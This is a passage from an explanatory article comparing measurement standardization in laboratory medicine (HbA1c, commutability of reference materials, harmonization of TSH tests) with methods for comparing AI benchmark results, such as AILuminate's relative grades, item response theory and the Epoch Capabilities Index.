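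Manufacturers can choose among many references of varying quality. The Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine (JCTLM) maintains a public database of reference materials, procedures and laboratories that have passed expert review. The committee also requires evidence that a new reference agrees with any already in use for the same measurand, so that manufacturers who choose different references get matching results.

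Certification tests the lower part of the chain. A manufacturer or laboratory measures 40 patient samples that a secondary reference laboratory also measures, according to NGSP's *Obtaining Certification*. To earn a laboratory certificate, a laboratory must get at least 36 of the 40 results within 5% of the reference laboratory's mean, according to NGSP's *Level II Laboratory Certification* (2024). At an A1c of 7.0%, that limit is 0.35 percentage points. The certificate lasts one year and covers only the instrument and reagents used in the comparison.

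Manufacturers take this test under ideal conditions, with one instrument and one batch of reagents, so a certificate is weak evidence of performance in ordinary hospitals. External quality assessment measures that performance directly. Three times a year, the College of American Pathologists sends the same five samples of fresh blood to more than 2,500 laboratories. Eight NGSP-certified reference methods determine the target values.

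Many surveys for other tests compare a laboratory only with others that use the same analyzer. This can reveal a badly run laboratory, but it misses any error that all analyzers of that type share. Ricós and colleagues instead checked 17 common tests in about 100 Spanish laboratories against targets from reference procedures. GGT and one other enzyme did well on all but one type of instrument, while most of the tests needed improvement. In an earlier trial with 20 laboratories, only about 45% could correctly state what their results were traceable to.

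European and American rules enforce these checks differently. A 1998 European directive required manufacturers to trace their calibrators to higher references where these exist. American rules focus more on the results. Since January 2025, all US surveys of HbA1c have had to use a limit of ±8%, and laboratories accredited by the College of American Pathologists must meet a stricter limit of ±6% (NGSP, 2026). The two approaches complement each other, because a survey can detect wrong results that occur despite a documented chain of references, but can't explain them.

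### How far agreement improved

The coefficient of variation (CV) between laboratories has fallen from above 20% before 1993 to less than 3%. *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* (Rohlfing, 2026) lists the CV across all methods and laboratories for every American survey since 2010. It was between 3.5% and 4.2% in 2010 and between 2.5% and 3.0% in 2026. By 2010, American experts considered the test consistent enough to use for diagnosis, according to *Hemoglobin A1c measurement for the diagnosis of Type 2 diabetes in children*.

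The reference systems probably don't account for all of the improvement. Some of the early improvement must have come from laboratories agreeing to report HbA1c rather than a broader group of molecules. Both reference systems existed by 2010, so much of the progress since then may be due to more precise instruments and to hospitals giving up the worst methods, which surveys helped identify.

The remaining differences matter near a cutoff. In the latest survey, one sample had a reference value of 6.34%, just below the 6.5% cutoff for diabetes. The laboratories' results averaged 6.33% with a standard deviation of 0.16. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about one laboratory in seven reported 6.5% or more.

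Differences between methods can be larger. On a sample with a reference value of 8.01%, laboratories using the Siemens Dimension Vista reported 7.56% on average, and those using the Tosoh G8 reported 8.35%. A patient who changed hospitals could appear to worsen by 0.8 percentage points with no change in health. Both averages are within the ±6% limit, which runs from 7.53% to 8.49%. In Europe, a trial with 2,166 laboratories in 17 countries likewise found low overall bias but continuing differences between laboratories, according to *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals*.

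Countries also still use different units. Japan has reported only NGSP percentages in clinical practice since 2014, while the IFCC prefers mmol/mol. Patients' results convert exactly, but quality measures such as the CV depend on the unit. Converting to percentages with the master equation adds 2.152 to every result, which raises the mean without changing the spread, so the same disagreement gives a smaller CV. The 2.6% CV for the sample near the cutoff would be almost 4% in mmol/mol.

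Even when methods perform well on average, one faulty method in wide use can give many patients wrong results. In the United Kingdom, HbA1c results from an assay made by Trinity Biotech shifted upward. Freeman (2026), in *Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK*, gives an estimate of 50,000 to 55,000 misdiagnosed people. Westgard QC's *PFLM Response to HbA1c bias review* cites Freeman for a similar figure but describes it as the number of patients recalled. Some recalled patients may have been correctly diagnosed, so the number of misdiagnoses is uncertain. NHS England began its review in spring 2025, after one hospital laboratory asked for help finding out whether the method was at fault.

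Standardization can't correct for differences between patients, because it applies the same calibration to everyone. The lifespan of red cells varies by about 20% from person to person, and longer-lived cells collect more glucose. Two people with the same average blood sugar can therefore have different HbA1c values, even if every laboratory measures them perfectly. Some people also have inherited variants of hemoglobin that distort results from methods based on electric charge but not from most others.

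Many other tests have not reached this level of agreement. One is C-peptide, a fragment that the body releases along with insulin, which doctors measure to see how much insulin a patient produces. In the College of American Pathologists' *2026 ABGIC A Accuracy Based Glucose Insulin and C Peptide* (2026), the CV between methods was 11% to 12% for C-peptide and generally below 3% for glucose. C-peptide has a reference method, but most routine methods gave results well above the reference values, which suggests that their manufacturers had not calibrated them correctly to that method.

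## Reference materials that fail: how commutability is tested

The traceability chain for hemoglobin A1c works partly because the pooled blood in the middle of the chain behaves like patients' blood. This property is called commutability. Many other reference materials lack it, even though they contain the right substance in an accurately known amount. Calibrating with one of them can make laboratories' results disagree more.

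### Why a processed sample can behave differently

Fresh blood spoils quickly, but a reference material often has to last more than ten years. *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025) describes how a European Commission laboratory turned donated blood into three long-lasting reference materials for measuring metals such as lead and mercury. Staff added calcium to make the blood clot, burst the cells with ultrasound, filtered out the debris, added dissolved metals and freeze-dried what remained.

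All this leaves the lead atoms unchanged but alters the mixture around them, which chemists call the matrix. An instrument may respond to the matrix as well as to the lead. Most of the laboratories that assigned the official values first dissolved the material in acid, which breaks down much of the matrix. Hospital laboratories usually just dilute the blood and measure it, so a change in the matrix is more likely to affect their results.

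In a protein reference material, the measured molecule itself can differ from the one in patients' blood. The World Health Organization (WHO) supplies a reference material for the soluble transferrin receptor, a protein fragment that doctors measure to detect iron deficiency. Insect cells carrying part of the human gene make its protein. Lyle, Budd and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability*, report that this protein is 20 amino acids shorter at one end than the natural one and lacks one of its sugar chains. Many blood tests detect proteins with antibodies, and an antibody that binds near the missing parts might bind the WHO version less well.

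Calibration carries any such error into patient results, as in the earlier example of an analyzer that read 10% too high only on the reference material. Similarly, an outside survey sample that behaves unlike patient blood can make two analyzers seem to disagree when their patient results match.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. Linsinger and colleagues mention a certified coal sample for which a laboratory's fast method for measuring volatility gave a different result from the international standard method. The laboratory had calibrated its method with other kinds of hard coal.

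### The IFCC test

The IFCC's working group on commutability published its recommendations in 2018. Nilsson, Budd and colleagues (2018), in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 2*, set out a test that compares a material with patient samples on two measurement procedures, x and y:

1. Before measuring anything, the analysts fix a limit, C, which is the largest difference they will tolerate between the material and patient samples. Miller, Schimmel and colleagues (2018), in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1*, prefer a limit based on how errors affect medical decisions.
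2. They collect at least 30 patient samples with concentrations around that of the material.
3. They measure every patient sample on both procedures, three times in a row, in an order unrelated to concentration. They measure the material in at least five places spread through the same run, so that they can detect any drift.
4. For each patient sample and for the material, they subtract the result on x from the result on y.

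The difference in bias is then

d = (y − x) for the material − mean (y − x) for the patient samples

If procedure y gives results 8% higher than x on everything, the 8% appears in both terms and cancels, so it doesn't count against the material. Calibration is supposed to remove this kind of shared difference.

The standard uncertainty of d combines the uncertainty of the two terms:

u = √((s_x² + s_y²) / p + s_B² / n)

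Here p is the number of positions in the run where the material appeared, and s_x and s_y are the standard deviations of its average results across those positions on the two procedures. There are n patient samples, and s_B is the standard deviation of their differences. Multiplying u by 1.9 gives the expanded uncertainty, U. Nilsson and colleagues chose this factor so that a material just beyond the limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

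There are three possible verdicts:

- If the whole interval from d − U to d + U lies between −C and +C, the material is commutable.
- If the whole interval lies outside those limits, the material is not commutable.
- If the interval crosses a limit, the test is inconclusive.

A material can't pass if U is larger than C, even if it behaves exactly like the patient samples. Nilsson and colleagues therefore recommend a study large enough to keep U below half of C. If the difference between the procedures changes with concentration, analysts use only the patient samples closest to the material. They should not extrapolate to concentrations where they have no patient samples.

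### The older test and its moving limit

*Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs)* describes an older test that is still in use. Analysts plot the patient results from one procedure against those from the other and fit a line. They then draw a prediction interval, a band around the line that should contain 95% of further patient samples. The material passes if it falls inside the band.

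The width of the band depends on how much the patient results scatter, so a worse procedure makes the test easier to pass. Suppose a material is off by 10%. If the patient differences have a standard deviation of 3%, the band extends about 6% to either side and the material fails. If it is 8%, the band extends about 16% and the same material passes.

Under the IFCC test with a limit of 5% and 30 patient samples, the noisier procedure adds 1.9 × 8/√30, or 2.8%, to the expanded uncertainty. If the material's own readings add little uncertainty, the interval for d runs from about 7% to 13%, so the material still fails.

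The older test also treats a lack of evidence against the material as evidence for it. Nilsson and colleagues point out that a material whose true bias lies exactly on the edge of the band has about a 50% chance of passing.

The IFCC test isn't always stricter, though. *Comparability of thyroid-stimulating hormone immunoassays using fresh frozen human sera* applied both tests to the same survey materials and found them commutable for three of seven pairs of procedures under the older test and five of seven under the IFCC test. A likely reason is that very precise procedures give the older test a narrow band, so it can reject a material over a difference too small to matter to a patient.

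### A material together with a pair of procedures

A certificate that calls a material "commutable" without naming the procedures is incomplete, because the verdict applies only to the two procedures compared. *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* compared five bedside glucose instruments with a hospital analyzer. Whole-blood samples at three concentrations were commutable on three, four and three of the five instruments, respectively. Commercial control materials and pooled serum were not commutable on any of them.

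If no reference procedure exists, analysts comparing ten routine procedures have to check all 45 pairs, but with a reference procedure they need only ten comparisons. Miller and colleagues want the documentation to list the instruments, reagents and batch numbers used to reach each verdict, because the verdict may no longer hold if a manufacturer reformulates a reagent.

A new batch of the material needs checking too. Deprez, Johansen and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch of a secondary calibrator*, allow a less demanding comparison between the new and original batches, with at least three patient samples as a safeguard. They warn against comparing each batch only with the one before it. If the limit is 5%, four successive replacements could each pass with a 2% shift in the same direction, leaving the last one 8% away from the original.

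A non-commutable material is sometimes still usable. *IFCC working group recommendations for correction of bias caused by non-commutability* (Camara, Budd and colleagues, 2020) describes a correction that applies to one procedure and has its own uncertainty. In the example of the analyzer that reads 10% too high only on the material, the laboratory would raise the material's assigned value by 10% for that analyzer alone. The correction works only while the error stays constant.

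### A WHO material and six tests for iron deficiency

Lyle and colleagues applied the IFCC approach to tests for the soluble transferrin receptor. This protein rises when the body lacks iron and, unlike the more common marker ferritin, doesn't rise with inflammation. The WHO released its reference material for these tests, 07/202, in 2009 without a comprehensive commutability study. A 2010 study found that the material greatly improved agreement between tests, but that study included only three serum samples.

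Lyle and colleagues tested serum from 20 donors with eight procedures. They dropped two procedures, one because several samples were below its measuring range and one because its results tracked the others poorly. They also tested six pools of human serum, three prepared under a published protocol called C37 and three in other ways. No reference procedure exists for this protein, so they compared each procedure with the average of three that agreed fairly well with the WHO material's assigned values.

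The manufacturers recalibrated their instruments with the WHO material and measured the donors' serum again. For the pools, Lyle and colleagues only recalculated the existing results. The table shows how far each procedure's median result for the donors was from the comparison value, in percent:

| Procedure | Before | After WHO material | After other pools | After C37 pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
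| Roche, first version | +151.4 | −28.2 | +2.8 | +0.8 |
| Roche, second version | +133.5 | +27.5 | −0.2 | +4.4 |
| Ramco | +203.5 | −13.8 | −11.0 | +4.2 |
| Beckman Access 2 | +6.8 | −5.3 | −2.5 | +0.3 |
| Beckman DxI 800 | −2.1 | −9.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Siemens BN ProSpec | −4.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 | −0.2 |
| Highest minus lowest | 207.8 | 55.7 | 13.8 | 4.6 |

Recalibrating to the WHO material reduced the overall spread by almost three quarters, but it widened the gap between the two Roche tests. Before recalibration, the first version's results were about 8% higher than the second's (2.514/2.335). Afterwards, the second version's were 78% higher than the first's (1.275/0.718). A hospital that used both versions would have had more consistent results without recalibration.

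These figures also allow a rough calculation of d. Assume that once all the procedures have been calibrated with the same material, they give the same result for it. The material's own difference is then zero, and d is simply the patients' remaining difference with its sign reversed. Lyle and colleagues based their limit on how much the protein naturally varies within one person (6.9%) and between people (19.1%):

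C = 0.25 × √(6.9² + 19.1²) ≈ 5.1%

For the second Roche test and the other pools, the patients' remaining difference is −0.2% with a standard deviation of 3.3%. So d is +0.2%, and with 20 patients U is 1.9 × 3.3/√20, or 1.4%. The same steps give the other rows:

| Procedure and material | Patients' standard deviation | d ± U | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roche, second version, with other pools | 3.3% | +0.2% ± 1.4% | commutable |
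| Ramco with other pools | 21.7% | +11.0% ± 9.2% | inconclusive |
| Roche, first version, with WHO material | 4.8% | +28.2% ± 2.0% | not commutable |

This calculation uses medians instead of means and leaves out the uncertainty of the material's own readings. The true intervals are therefore somewhat wider, but the last row would still fail.

Lyle and colleagues instead judged the WHO material and all the pools commutable with all six procedures, based on the measurements made before recalibration. That is hard to reconcile with a 55.7% spread after calibration. Their test may have missed a real difference between the insect-cell protein and the natural one, a difference they suggest as one reason the pools did better. Or the manufacturers, each following its own protocol, may have introduced new errors when they diluted the material and calibrated with it. The Ramco verdict is also doubtful,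 because its patient results scatter so much that U exceeds 5.1% with only 20 patients. Lyle and colleagues may have calculated the uncertainty differently.

*IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 3* (Budd, Weykamp and colleagues, 2018) describes a second kind of test, which checks directly whether calibrating with the material brings patient results closer together. The spreads in the bottom row of the first table come from this approach. It gives a calibrator's users better evidence because it includes everything that can go wrong during calibration. Manufacturers have not yet calibrated instruments with the pools, so the pools' 13.8% and 4.6% are still best cases.

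### Metals in blood, and a test that rarely reaches a verdict

Linsinger and colleagues used 42 patient samples to test the commutability of their three freeze-dried blood reference materials for cadmium, chromium, mercury, nickel, lead and thallium. Twenty samples came from donors likely to have raised levels, such as smokers and metalworkers, and the other 22 had metals added to cover the full range. They ran each material as six separate samples.

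One laboratory dissolved the blood in acid and measured the metals in it with a mass spectrometer. A second only diluted the blood before using a mass spectrometer. A third diluted it and measured how much light the metal atoms absorbed, but only for cadmium and lead.

To set the limits, Linsinger and colleagues looked up the largest errors that survey organizers in various countries allow. For lead in the low and medium materials, the median limit was 20 micrograms per liter (µg/L). They set C at three eighths of that, or 7.5 µg/L, because under the rule for combining independent uncertainties, adding a component three eighths as large as the rest raises the total by only 7%.

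These are the results for lead:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified lead (µg/L) | 18.6 | 182 | 440 |
| Limit C (µg/L) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| C as a share of the certified value | 40% | 4% | 3% |
| Acid method compared with dilution and mass spectrometry | commutable | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Acid method compared with dilution and light absorption | commutable | not commutable | inconclusive |

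The low material passed both comparisons, but its limit was ten times as wide in relative terms, so the table doesn't show that it resembles patient blood more closely than the other materials do.

Of the study's 22 verdicts across all the metals, 5 were "commutable", 1 was "not commutable" and 16 were inconclusive. The limits were too tight for the number of measurements. For most metals, Linsinger and colleagues would have needed about 20 samples of each material instead of six. For the high lead level, they calculated that they would have needed 135 samples of the material and 164 patient samples. Taking each measurement three times helped less than it should have, because all three readings came from the same prepared sample and shared any error made in preparing it.

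The need for large studies is a general problem with this test. *Impact of the manufacturing process on the commutability of erythropoietin control materials* planned for a material with a true bias of 10%, against a limit of 20%. Even with the bias at half the limit, an 80% chance of correctly passing the material required 80 patient samples measured in triplicate and 40 readings of the material.

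Linsinger and colleagues then widened their limits. They calculated that results would still be good enough for medical use despite the extra uncertainty, so they judged the materials commutable for every metal they could evaluate. Miller and colleagues allow analysts to reconsider a limit that no available material can meet. But a limit chosen after the results are in protects much less against wishful thinking, and one of Linsinger's materials had clearly failed the original limit. The revised verdict is best read as a claim that the remaining error is tolerable.

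*Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* reports that there is not yet an agreed way to choose the limit. Two competent groups could therefore test the same material, obtain the same d and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is commutable.

### What is missing for common blood tests

In 2021, a task force of the JCTLM checked whether the references in the committee's database were good enough for 13 common tests. *Optimizing Available Tools for Achieving Result Standardization* (Panteghini, Braga and colleagues) reports that manufacturers could achieve adequate traceability for most of them. But five tests had no suitable commutable material for calibration: hemoglobin, urea, bilirubin, vitamin D and the liver enzyme alanine aminotransferase.

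A manufacturer can work around this gap by sending patient samples to a laboratory that runs the reference procedure. The samples replace the reference material and need no commutability test, because they are what the material is supposed to resemble. However, they are harder to obtain in quantity, and few laboratories offer the service.

For chloride, the problem was the reference procedure's uncertainty. The body keeps chloride within a narrow range, so even small errors matter, and the task force's target for a patient's result was a standard uncertainty of 0.49%. It allowed references to account for a third of that, or 0.16%. The best available reference procedure had an uncertainty of about 0.50%, which exceeds the target for the patient's result even before the manufacturer and the hospital add their own uncertainty. For bilirubin, the target was 10.5% and the reference procedure's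 uncertainty was 0.75%.

The JCTLM discussed such failures again at a 2025 workshop. *Result harmonization in medical laboratories* (Badrick, Beasley-Green and colleagues, 2026) traces past failures to five causes. Three are scientific: an unclear measurand, poor commutability, and procedures that respond to different things. The other two are inconsistent handling of reference materials and manufacturers that never adopt the new standard.

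The measurand for HbA1c was unclear until chemists agreed on which molecules to count. The transferrin receptor tests may illustrate poor commutability, inconsistent handling or both. Badrick and colleagues add that manufacturers often declare their tests traceable without implementing traceability correctly, so the claim is weak evidence that results will agree.

### Why calibration can't fix a difference in selectivity

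Selectivity is how well a procedure responds to only the intended substance. It is a particular problem for immunoassays, which use antibodies to detect a molecule. Each antibody binds to one small part of the molecule, and manufacturers choose different antibodies and often keep the details secret.

Suppose that a hormone circulates both whole and as a broken fragment. Test A's antibody binds to a part that both forms have, while test B's binds to a part that the fragment has lost. In made-up units, three patients might look like this:

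| Patient | Whole hormone | Fragment | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Multiplying B's results by 1.25 makes the tests agree on patient 1, but patient 2 then gets 5 from B and 10 from A. A more elaborate conversion can't help either, because A gives both patients a 10 and no formula can turn that into both an 8 and a 4. The tests also rank patients 2 and 3 in opposite orders by hormone level.

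Miller and colleagues call such a discrepancy a sample-specific effect. It is a fixed error for any one patient, so repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it. Across many patients it looks like random scatter, and it enters the commutability formula through s_B. Measuring more patients gives a more precise estimate of the average difference but doesn't reduce the error for each patient.

After recalculation with the C37 pools, the Ramco test's median was only 4.2% from the comparison value, but the differences for individual donors still had a standard deviation of 16.8%. A reader who saw only the medians would have judged the recalculation a success.

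Tests for cancer markers have the same problem. Badrick and colleagues report that results for four common markers, CEA, CA 15-3, CA 19-9 and CA 125, did not agree well enough between manufacturers. In a check at one laboratory, recalibration reduced the average differences for all four, but important differences remained for individual samples. Doctors who follow a tumor by tracking a patient's marker over time need the tests to agree on that patient's samples.

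The model-by-harness interactions described earlier are the same kind of problem. On MMLU, a correction between letter scoring and whole-answer scoring that was derived from LLaMA 65B would have been badly wrong for Falcon 40B. If the two scoring methods measure different abilities, no choice of reference model would remove the disagreement between them.

Badrick and colleagues conclude that a manufacturer whose test lacks selectivity must either redesign it or accept that standardization is impossible. It can be hard to tell which test is at fault. Theodorsson (2022), in *Harmonization as a method for standardization in Laboratory Medicine*, warns that a procedure whose results look like outliers may be better at diagnosing disease than procedures that agree with one another. In the example above, B is the better test if only the whole hormone affects health, even if ten other manufacturers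 sell tests like A. Before excluding an outlier, a committee should therefore check whether it has defined the measurand correctly.

### Harmonization without a higher reference

For many substances, chemists have neither a reference procedure nor a suitable reference material. The international standard ISO 21151:2020 describes how to make results agree anyway. Theodorsson explains the process, which starts with a panel of samples from healthy and sick people:

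1. An international organization prepares the panel and sends it to the manufacturers.
2. Each manufacturer measures the panel with its existing calibration.
3. The organization uses the results to assign one agreed value to each sample.
4. Each manufacturer works out a correction that brings its own results into line with the agreed values, and builds it into its calibration.
5. The manufacturers measure a separate set of samples to confirm that the corrections work on samples that did not help to produce them.

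Suppose three procedures give 2.0, 2.4 and 3.1 for the same sample, and the organization assigns the average, 2.5. Multiplying the three results by 1.25, 1.04 and 0.81 respectively corrects them to 2.5. In practice, each correction has to fit many samples across the measuring range.

The fifth step guards against a correction that works only on the first panel. It can't show that 2.5 is the true concentration. If all three procedures overestimate the hormone, they will agree on an overestimate after the correction. Doctors can still use the results if researchers set the cutoffs on the same scale, as doctors continued to use the old diabetes trial's scale for HbA1c.

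The agreed values also depend on which procedures took part. The panel eventually runs out, so its makers have to describe it in enough detail for someone to prepare a similar one. Pooling, freezing or adding preservatives can change how the samples behave, so processed panels need a commutability test like any other reference material.

Thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), the thyrotropin mentioned at the beginning, is the best-known case. Doctors measure it to check whether the thyroid gland is working properly. Since no pure preparation can represent it, an IFCC committee developed a harmonization process instead, and its researchers published evidence in 2016 and 2017 that the approach was feasible.

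Badrick and colleagues write that by March 2026 TSH tests agreed better than before, but manufacturers had still not formally implemented the process. They blame weak enforcement, little demand from doctors, the cost to manufacturers and the burden of satisfying different regulators around the world. Volunteers coordinate the work, and collecting and distributing the patient samples involves more and more paperwork. No international organization had a mandate from regulators to run such projects in 2022, when Theodorsson called for one.

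## Putting different tests on one scale without a reference procedure

AI evaluators, like the chemists who measure TSH, have many procedures and no agreed reference to check them against. They have still found two ways to compare results. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks with companies and universities, grades each system against reference systems run on the same test. Epoch AI, UK AISI and others use a statistical method from educational testing that can compare models run on different tests.

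### Grades relative to other models

AILuminate is MLCommons' safety benchmark for chatbots. The official test sends a system 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. A group of specially trained grader models marks each response as violating the rules or not. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, base most grades on a ratio:

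S* = system's violation rate / reference violation rate

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | violation rate below 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more |

MLCommons sets the reference using "accessible" systems, which have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. It takes the two that do best on the test and uses the higher of their violation rates as the reference.

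Suppose that these two systems give 120 and 192 violating responses to the 12,000 prompts. The reference rate is 192/12,000, or 1.6%. A new chatbot with 300 violating responses has a rate of 2.5%, so its S* is 2.5/1.6, or 1.56, and its grade is Fair. With 287 violating responses, its grade would have been Good. The standard error of a 2.5% rate on 12,000 prompts is 0.14 percentage points, or about 17 responses. This is more than the 13-response difference, so chance alone could decide between the two grades.

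Ghosh and colleagues expect grader error to matter more than chance. They designed the grader to miss few violations, which makes false alarms common. They argue that the reference systems' scores have the same bias, so it largely cancels in the ratio. That holds for missed violations. If the grader misses a fifth of each system's violations, both rates fall by a fifth and S* stays the same.

False alarms don't cancel this way, because they add a similar amount to both rates. Suppose the reference's true rate is 1% and the chatbot's is 3.5%, which should make the chatbot Poor. A grader that catches every violation but flags 2% of harmless responses would report 3.0% and 5.4%. S* would fall from 3.5 to 1.8, and the chatbot would be rated Fair. With the same grader, a chatbot that never broke a rule would have a measured rate of 2%, twenty times the limit for Excellent.

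A grade also depends on how good the reference is. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades Google's Gemma 2 9b Very Good in English, while the French version of the page grades it Good. Gemma is small enough to be a reference system. If it was one of the two reference systems in English, the other must have had at least twice as many violations. Its lower grade in French could mean that Gemma produces more violations in French, or only that the other reference system produces fewer.

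Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, which will raise the standard. If the reference rate in the example fell from 1.6% to 0.8%, the unchanged chatbot would drop from Fair to Poor. A buyer therefore can't compare grades from different releases without knowing both reference rates. In mid-2026, MLCommons still listed the safety benchmark as version 1.0 and a draft jailbreak benchmark as version 0.5. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a version 1.1 in English and French with the same grade boundaries. It also ties each official score to a release and treats a chatbot with a new system prompt or temperature as a different system.

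### Item response theory

AILuminate can only compare systems that took the same test. Educational testers often have to compare students who didn't, because they write new exam questions every year. Item response theory lets them do this by giving every question a difficulty and every student an ability on the same scale. The usual formula for the probability that a student passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

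Here θ (theta) is the student's ability and b is the item's difficulty. A student whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point.

For AI models, θ is the model's tendency to give whatever response the benchmark counts as right. Take an easy item with a = 1 and b = −1, and a hard one with a = 2 and b = 1:

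| Ability θ | Chance of passing the easy item | Chance of passing the hard item |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 2% |
| 0 | 73% | 12% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 88% |

Suppose one model passes 73% of a set of items like the easy one, and another passes 50% of a set like the hard one. The second model is more able despite its lower score, with a θ of 1 compared with 0 for the first, although the two never answered the same question.

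The analyst doesn't know the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the record of passes and failures. The scale's zero point is arbitrary because only the difference θ − b affects P. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change any prediction.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks with

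score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. They left out models with three scores or fewer, because the method depends on models that took several benchmarks.

For example, suppose both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2. Model Y has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so it can't yet be compared with X. Model Z has taken both. Its 73% on the easy benchmark gives it a capability of 1, so its 12% on the hard one means the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 3. Y's capability is therefore also 3, and Y ranks above X.

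Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

The public index uses the same method with a different scale. Its scores are not percentages, and a single score means nothing by itself, but a difference between two scores can be converted into time. On the original scale, the frontier advances by 0.55 a year, so a lead of 0.2 equals a little over four months of progress. Leads have usually been short. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 stayed on top for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A model that leads the index is not necessarily better at any particular task.

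### Eight safety benchmarks and three traits

A single number works less well for safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with two researchers from UK AISI, collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. The study estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then used the 134 models with complete data to look for a few underlying traits, called factors, that could explain how the abilities vary together.

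One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three factors are:

- refusal strictness, on which models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones
- truthfulness, which is almost unrelated to refusal strictness
- contextual harm, which overlaps with refusal strictness but lacks its tendency toward refusing harmless requests

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider at least two factors well established and the third less certain. Whether there are two factors or three, averaging all eight benchmarks makes little sense, because a gain on one can accompany a loss on another. Scores on HarmBench, which tests refusal of harmful requests, correlate at about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests willingness to answer harmless ones.

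The factors also depend on which tests the analysis includes. *BenchMIRT*, published in September 2026 by the nonprofit research institute Ai2, analyzed 100 models on ten safety and six reasoning benchmarks and found two dimensions, safety and general reasoning. Scores on BBQ, the test of social bias, followed the reasoning dimension much more closely than the safety dimension. A laboratory that used BBQ to link two sets of safety scores would partly be linking them by how well the models reason.

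### Ten well-chosen questions

Once the items have difficulties, evaluators can shorten a test by choosing each question to suit the model, as some computerized school exams do. The program estimates the model's ability, asks the most informative question for a model of that ability, updates the estimate and repeats. Its measure of how informative an item is comes from the same formula:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

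For a model with an ability of 0, the easy item above provides 0.20 units of information and the hard item provides 0.42, so the program would ask the hard one. At an ability of −1, the easy item provides 0.25 and the hard item only 0.07, because the model would almost certainly fail the hard one, so the program would choose the easy one.

About ten questions chosen this way were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, cutting the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. The errors were 18% to 34% smaller than with ten random questions, and the rankings correlated with those from the full benchmarks at 0.92 to 0.94. In longer tests of 50 questions, however, random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

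Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on models they had left out when estimating the difficulties. But they chose those models at random from the same collection, so the result doesn't show that the ten questions will suit next year's models. It also doesn't show that the full benchmark predicts how a model behaves with real users.

### These questions or questions like them

An evaluator also has to decide whether a score describes the items on the test or items of that kind. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. They tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

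Suppose a model always gives the same answers on GPQA-Diamond and gets 150 of the 198 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is 75.8%, with no random error. As an estimate of the model's generalized accuracy, however, 75.8% has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a mixed model, a relative of item response theory that treats question difficulties as random draws from a wider population. It gave narrower error margins than simple averaging but required more assumptions about the data. It also distinguishes questions a language model consistently gets wrong from those it gets wrong only on some tries. The language models tested averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about judging logical arguments. They tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong,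 while their answers to the same logic question more often switched between right and wrong.

NIST also found that the difficulty labels GPQA's question writers assigned were only weakly related to the estimates of how hard the questions were for models. The labels may be inaccurate, or different questions may be hard for people and for models. If the second explanation is right, evaluators can't rely on human exams for difficulty estimates.

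### Whether an item keeps its difficulty

All of this linking assumes that an item has the same difficulty and discrimination in every configuration and for every kind of model. This assumption corresponds to commutability in a reference material. If it fails for an item, linking through that item gives the wrong conversion between the two sets of scores.

Educational testers check it by looking for differential item functioning, where an item is harder for one group than for another of the same ability. For a math question about cricket scores, they might compare students with similar total scores, some from countries where people play cricket and some from elsewhere. If 80 of 100 pass in the first group and 50 of 100 in the second, the odds of passing are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 4. For an item with a = 1, that corresponds to a difference in difficulty of ln 4, or about 1.4.

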